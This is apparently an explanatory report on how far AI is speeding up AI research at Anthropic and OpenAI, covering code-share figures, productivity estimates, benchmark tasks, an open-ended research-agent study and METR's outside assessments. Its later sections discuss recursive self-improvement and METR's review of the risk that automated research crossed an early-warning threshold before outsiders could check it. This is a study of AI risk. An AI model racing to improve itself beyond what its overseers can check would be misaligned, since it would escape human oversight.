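|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share of merged code written by Claude | A few percent before February 2025, over 80% in May 2026 |
| Anthropic | Code merged per engineer per day | 8 times the 2024 level by the second quarter of 2026 |
| Anthropic | Research staff's estimates of their own output | About 4 times what it would be without AI (March 2026) |
| Anthropic | Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August |
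| OpenAI | Working time of agents | 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work (August 2026) |
| OpenAI | Successful tasks of 4 to 8 hours in which a person had to step in | Over half (six months to July 2026) |

All six rows describe activity or the division of labour, not how much faster either company makes discoveries. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity and expects the true gain in March was somewhat below fourfold. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR also doubts staff surveys as evidence, because people answer such questions so inaccurately.

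In Anthropic's index, Claude "leads" a piece of work when it reaches AL4 on Epoch AI's scale, which means that it can do most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without people. More than 90% of the company's AI research and development is at AL3 or above, where AI at least collaborates, and none is at AL5. Anthropic based the ratings on internal messages and documents. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company concedes there is no standard method and that using AI to judge AI's work is risky.

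OpenAI says it has built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its figure of 3.1 agent-workdays measures how long agents run, regardless of what they achieve, so a day an agent spends failing at something a person could do in an hour still counts as a day. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

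OpenAI's researchers are also running more experiments each than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, but the company has far more computers now. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on Astra, its most capable model, for security reasons. The computing used for one kind of training experiment on Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week, but researchers moved most of it to other models, and total use hardly changed. They evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting, which suggests that the supply of computers limits how many they can run.

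### From eight times the code to research output

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to estimate how much an eightfold increase in code raises research output (Kwa 2026). He starts with the cost-share rule, using time instead of money. If coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, and nothing else got faster, research output per person rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

The estimated gain is between about 2.6 and 3.1 times, whether code is a poor or a good substitute for other research work. Kwa explains that if it is a poor substitute, researchers stop coding once they have enough code and spend the time they save on other work. Code output could then rise eightfold only if AI had made coding enormously faster, which frees a lot of time. If code is a good substitute, a smaller speed-up is enough to produce the same rise, because researchers spend more of their day coding.

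Kwa also thinks the eightfold rise is evidence against very strong bottlenecks. If projects needed code and other work in fixed proportions, and coding took half the time, even instant coding could only double the amount of research, so researchers would have no use for more than twice as much code. If substituting between code and other work were nearly as difficult as Demirer and colleagues estimate, an eightfold rise would require Anthropic's staff to write code more than 100 times faster than before while spending less than 4% of their time on it.

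Kwa finds that implausible, but the two estimates could also be reconciled if much of the new code is worth little. Kwa describes colleagues at METR who now build elaborate charts and web pages that they would never have written by hand. AI also tends to use more lines for the same job. By a rough estimate, developers in METR's 2025 trial wrote 1.8 times as much code for a task when they could use AI. After allowing for some of these problems, Kwa estimates a gain of about 2.5 times per researcher, but says that others at METR disagree.

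Demirer and colleagues' results suggest a lower figure. The developers they studied made 2.8 times as many changes but published 1.3 times as many releases. If finished work at Anthropic rose with code according to the same power law, eight times the code would mean about 1.7 times the finished work. Ordinary software releases may be a poor model for AI research, but the calculation shows how much the estimate depends on the value of the extra code.

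### Tasks with a score and questions without one

AI does best in research when somebody has already decided what counts as success. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the program run faster without changing the results. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster in May 2025, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview had made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic warns that real training would speed up by far less than 52 times, because the starting program leaves so much room for improvement.

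In another test, Anthropic's agents studied whether a weaker AI model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 total hours, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and the way to score it. Their method also did not work as well on full-size models.

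Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested how an AI agent does research without a score to aim at. They gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 the main questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agent could not look up the answers. It had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, further money for experiments and full use of the internet. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed what the agent had written.

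The agent did all the programming without help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agent had started with ideas much like those of the original authors, then dismissed them after trying them on small or artificial datasets. Within ten hours it had dropped its most ambitious aims in both projects. When automated reviewers criticised the work, it added caveats instead of redesigning the study. It left more than half of the $3,000 unspent in both runs. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures.

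Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Passing blind review doesn't prove much either, because a company can submit many AI-written papers and report only the successes, and because reviewers are inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, it found that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if they had been reviewed again.

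AI models seem to be getting better at judging which direction research should take, although this is still a weakness. Anthropic found 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and it asked its models what to do next at each one. Another copy of Claude rated the suggestions from the best model of November 2025 above the researcher's choice in 51% of cases, and those from Mythos Preview in 64%. At 127 moments when the researcher had made a good choice, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time.

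### Whether AI itself is improving faster

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, said that AI's effect on the company's overall rate of progress was "well short of a sustained, AI-attributable doubling". Engineering had sped up more than research judgement.

This is compatible with researchers getting twice as much done. AI research also needs computers for experiments, and Kwa cites an estimate of the pace of research that gives researchers' work an exponent of 0.55 and computing 0.45. If each researcher produces 2.8 times as much and computing stays the same, research goes about 1.8 times as fast (2.8^0.55). To double the pace of research, AI would have to make each researcher about 3.5 times as productive.

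The estimates rose during the year. By September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.) In November, METR published the first detailed outside check, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), after Anthropic gave METR access to internal data.

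According to Mowshowitz, METR concluded that AI capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI is probably responsible for most of the acceleration. The estimate includes models that Anthropic had not released, and the change is much less obvious without them.

This figure is the closest of all these to a measured rate of progress, and it is much larger than anything economists have found for research as a whole. But in April Anthropic meant a doubling attributable to AI, which is not quite the same as a doubled pace. If the pace rose from 100 to 200 and AI accounted for 60 of the extra 100, AI by itself made progress 1.6 times as fast. More computers and staff could explain the other 40.

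The estimated acceleration also depends on which model marks the start of the new trend. Depending on that choice, Anthropic's estimates in the spring ranged from less than a doubling to more than a fourfold increase. Two or three unusually good models in a row could look like a lasting change.

Outsiders can't fully examine METR's reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping its competitors. METR says much of the removed evidence could support more than one interpretation. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, but Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks.

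METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. If so, the acceleration began well before anyone outside the company could check it.

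### Early computers and AI compared

Like early computers, AI has helped most where people already knew what they wanted. Researchers seem to gain most from it in fields with plenty of data or with results that a program can check.

The company that let changes through without human review also resembles the factory owners who first used electric motors to turn their old shafts. Reading every change made sense when people wrote code slowly. If AI writes most of the code, the company may need a different way to find mistakes, and the larger gains may come only after it has one. Anthropic says human review has become a bottleneck there too. An automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its Claude website.

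AI has spread through programming much faster than computers spread through universities. Universities took nearly twenty years to get their first computers, while the share of Anthropic's code written by Claude rose from a few percent to over 80% in about fifteen months. Scientists also used computers to return to neglected ideas, but so far AI seems to draw them towards the same few areas.

5% is far too low an estimate of computing's share of an AI company's costs. By August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices, or about $150,000 over 250 working days. That is as much as many researchers earn, and it doesn't include the cost of computers for experiments.

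The share also appears to be rising. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies report how much of their research spending goes to capital, which includes computers, because tests of AI's abilities may not reflect how companies use it. Anthropic has published some figures on how it divides its computing, and in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* it promises to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company with access to its data.
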